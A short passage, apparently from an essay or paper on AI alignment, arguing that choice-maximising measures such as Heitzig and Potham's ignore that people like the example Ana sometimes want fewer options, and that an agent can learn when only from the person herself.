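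Neither measure accounts for the possibility that a person may want fewer choices. Heitzig and Potham's measure penalises long menus only because people make mistakes, so someone who never made mistakes would always score higher with more dinners to choose from. After a day of meetings, Ana may be able to pick the right dinner out of eight and still wish that nobody had asked. If she tells the agent to keep crisps out of the house, obeying her removes an option and lowers her score. Designers could count the power to make such rules as an option in itself, but the agent would still need to know when she wants to use it. Ana wants choices on Sundays but not on Thursdays, while her neighbour would be glad to have none on Sundays, and the agent can learn Ana's preference only from her.
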